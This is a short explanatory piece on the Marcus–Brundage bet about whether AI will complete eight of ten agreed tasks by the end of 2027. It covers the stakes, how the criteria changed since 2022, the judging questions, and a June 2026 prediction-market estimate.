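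A fair panel could probably decide that AI meets three of the five criteria today. Models discuss novels and films in detail, and AI systems write computer-checked proofs of very difficult theorems. People could still argue over the meaning of "bug-free" in the fourth criterion and "arbitrary" in the last. Cooking is the clearest failure, but the bet allowed two failures.

On December 30, 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that make sense only for someone more than 91% sure of winning. The risk is smaller than it looks, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the result only decides which charities get the money.

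The new list keeps four of the five criteria from 2022 and drops the one about cooking. It adds New York Times-quality obituaries, legal briefs without invented cases, and quick mastery of almost any new video game. It also adds Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Marcus's bar is therefore much higher than in 2022, and a system that met all four of the old criteria would meet only half of the eight it needs.

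Brundage can lose two tasks and still win. If AI fails at the books and the screenplays, it must succeed at everything else, including the Nobel-caliber discovery. Such a discovery looked remote in 2024 but is now much more plausible, because AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much the humans contributed. The humbler tasks may turn out to be harder, since a single invented court case could make a legal brief fail. In June 2026, Accrue listed a Manifold market with 120 traders that put Brundage's chance of winning at 25%.
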